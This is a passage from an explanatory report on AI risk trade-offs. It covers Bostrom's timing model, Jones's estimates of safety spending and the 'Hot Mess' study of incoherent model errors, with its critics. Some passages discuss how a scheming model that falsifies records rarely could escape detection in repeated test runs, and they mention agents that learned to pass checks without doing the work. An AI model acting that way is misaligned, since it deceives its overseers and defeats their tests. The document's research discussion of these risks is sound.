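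Risk at launch = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (about 0.0007), and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The waiting times in the table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the launch risks come from the formula.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
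|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The strangest result is in the first row, where safety work is slow. There, a 69% chance of extinction is acceptable in the model because another year of research would prevent less expected loss than that year's ordinary deaths would cause. Discounting later years of life by 3% a year changes this a lot, raising the wait in that row from zero to 29 years when the starting risk is 50%.

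More detailed versions of Bostrom's analysis assume that safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In these versions, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by pushing the work into military programmes, and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

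#### Whose lives count?

Bostrom's models include only people alive now. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out future generations and many things people care about besides the length and quality of their own lives. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

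In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom has said that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. That is a fair defence of the research, but it also means the 97% can't serve as an estimate of the risk humanity should accept.

Even the people alive now have different interests. Suppose a 20-year-old has 60 years left, an 85-year-old has 6, and success would give each of them 20 more. Under the simple model, the 20-year-old would accept a risk of up to 25% and the 85-year-old up to 77%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and expects the old and the sick to benefit from an earlier launch.

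One reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. The simple model rules out any gamble with less than a 2.9% chance of success, but it would justify one with a 3% chance, which few people would call prudent.

#### Can anything offset extinction?

Bostrom notes that the probability in his models can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A 20% chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of 20% of people. If future people matter at all, the two are not equally bad, and netting lives saved against lives lost leaves out the difference. The certain deaths would leave more than 6 billion people who can have children, while the death of everyone could mean that no one ever lives again.

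Some people go further and hold that no number of saved lives could justify risking extinction. This is hard to apply literally, because every option may carry some risk. Refusing to build superintelligence leaves humanity exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which better technology might help prevent.

A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. The invoice company can reasonably net its errors against its savings because it processes a million invoices a year, so the savings arrive and can pay for the losses. Extinction would happen once, with no later years to average it over and nobody left to compensate. A net figure can still inform the decision, but the savings could not make up for the loss afterwards.

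Giving weight to humanity's long-term survival can greatly reduce the acceptable risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks.

### What is it worth to reduce the risk?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied both whether to develop a dangerous AI and how much to spend on making it safer. His answers to the first question vary widely with his assumptions. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that brings rapid economic growth but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. If extra income loses its value fairly slowly as people get richer, they should accept a 33% risk. If it loses its value faster, they should accept 2% or less, because they value a longer life more than additional goods. But if AI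 also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises to about 25% even in this second case. Longer lives matter more than higher incomes in Jones's analysis, as they do in Bostrom's.

To estimate how much to spend on reducing the risk, Jones takes the development of AI as given. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). Jones's main case assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

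| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can eliminate at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| Future people count too, equal in number to those alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. An approximate test shows why. Spending is worthwhile only if this product is above 1:

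Share of avoidable risk that a year's GDP removes × years of spending × value of the avoidable risk, in years of GDP per person

In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

The weakest assumption is how much safety research lowers the chance of extinction per dollar, which nobody has measured. Also, 15.8% of US GDP is over $4 trillion a year, far more than today's safety researchers could use. Jones compares the problem with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a 0.3% mortality risk, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether that was the right amount. It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65% of the simulations, even without counting future generations.

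Jones weighs the benefits of AI against its risks when asking whether to develop it, but leaves the benefits out when asking how much to spend on safety. The invoice example used net cost for the first kind of question and gross cost for the second. Bostrom's simple model shows why both are needed. Under that model, developing AI is worthwhile even at a risk of up to 97%, yet lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy (0.01 × 1,400), so a person could favor development at that risk and still think safety research is well worth its cost.

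### Will capable models fail by accident?

So far, this report has counted accidents and misalignment separately. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) suggests that accidents may account for more of the future harm than many researchers expect. It examines whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently.

The researchers run a model many times on the same task and divide its error into two parts:

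Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the results differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the mean squared error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent pays the same $1,000 invoice many times, and its payments average $970 with a standard deviation of $40. The squared bias is 900 and the variance is 1,600, so the error-incoherence is 64% (1,600 ÷ 2,500).

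Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, mostly with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were equally or less consistent.

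The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They still worry about models that consistently pursue a badly chosen goal because training rewarded it. The agents in the previous section that learned to pass checks without doing the work are probably an example.

#### The critics

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post by the forum user RobertM, argues that this narrow measure shows little about whether a superintelligent system would be dangerous. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from inconsistency, not the size of the error. If the invoice agent improved until its payments averaged $997 with a standard deviation of $4, its total error would fall by 99% while its error-incoherence stayed at 64%. A highly capable system could make few errors, nearly all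 of them inconsistent, and still be very good at achieving its goals.

RobertM also thinks the researchers overstated the results on model size. Replying to *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the researchers agreed that parts of their blog post were sloppy and revised it, but they defended the paper, pointing out that two of their three comparisons by size or intelligence showed smarter systems being less consistent. Those two comparisons are weak evidence, because one is a survey of people's opinions about which animals, organisations and AI systems are coherent, and the other trains small models on a toy mathematical problem.

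The finding about longer tasks is stronger. Hägele and colleagues found that long attempts were less consistent than short ones even on the same question. But this finding too has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the inconsistency could come from the questions, since a short argument may be able to justify fewer of the possible answers than a long one. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that "incoherence" covers several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

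The biggest difficulty for accident accounting is that bias and variance don't correspond to misalignment and accidents. An agent that always reads one supplier's 8s as 6s is biased, but its errors are accidents because it is trying to do its job. An agent that deliberately falsifies a record in one run out of a hundred is misaligned, even though its behaviour is inconsistent. Thirty runs would contain no falsified records about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). The researchers reply that a scheming model would show up as bias because it would keep achieving the same unwanted outcome. That is true only if the model acts often rather than waiting for a rare opportunity.

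The models also date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current agents. If they do, some of the expected harm counts as accidents rather than misalignment, but the total stays the same.

### Accidents can be catastrophic too

Accidents can be large. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the plant melts down. Researchers have seen a milder version in tests where models run a simulated vending-machine business. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. The worst outcome in those tests is a simulated bankruptcy, but the same breakdown could kill people if the agent controlled a power grid.

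People could lose control of AI systems even if those systems share no goal. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the "Hot Mess" researchers, has called losing control of a collection of hot messes a worryingly plausible risk.

Human workers can also cause catastrophic accidents, so agents' risk of causing one can be compared with a human baseline, unlike the risk of an AI takeover. Operators' mistakes contributed to the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, for example. Suppose the people who run dangerous systems have a 0.015% chance each year of causing a $100 trillion accident, and agents doing the same work have a 0.04% chance. Suppose the agents also save $20 billion a year on ordinary accidents.

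| Agents compared with people | Net cost per year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary accidents | −$20 billion |
| Catastrophic accidents (0.025% × $100 trillion) | +$25 billion |
| Total | +$5 billion |

The agents are slightly worse overall, but their record would almost certainly look better. With a 0.04% chance of catastrophe each year, there is a 98% chance of no catastrophe in 50 years, and the recorded saving would be $20 billion in each of those years. A low net accident cost calculated only from recorded accidents is therefore weak evidence about the safety of agents that control anything capable of killing millions of people.

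### What this means for priorities

As with the invoice company's fix, a low net accident cost is no reason to skip cheap prevention. In the original example, suppose tighter permissions and better backups cost $1 billion a year and prevented 10% of the agents' accidents. They would save $12 billion a year in accident costs, even if the net accident cost were negative.

To do as much good, $1 billion spent on preventing misalignment would have to lower the yearly probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.012 percentage points, for instance from 0.1% to 0.088%. For extinction, with an assigned cost of $80,000 trillion, a reduction of 0.000015 percentage points would be enough. Jones had to guess whether any research programme can achieve either reduction.

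The best use of the next billion dollars can also change as the easy fixes run out. If preventing another 10% of the remaining accidents would save $10.8 billion but cost $15 billion, it isn't worth doing, however large the gross total is. Misalignment research could then be the better choice even if accidents remained the larger problem.

Some measures help with both accidents and misalignment. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it by mistake or on purpose. Other measures, such as averaging several answers from the same model, mainly prevent accidents. When Hägele and colleagues tried this, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers but the bias didn't change. Averaging would therefore catch many random mistakes but do little about a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal. It is also impractical for actions that can't be undone, such as sending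 a payment.

Preventing accidents can conflict with preventing a catastrophe. Developers often reduce an agent's mistakes by making it more capable, and a more capable agent could do more damage if it were misaligned. If an upgrade saved $12 billion a year in accidents but raised the yearly probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.012 percentage points, its expected cost would exceed the savings.
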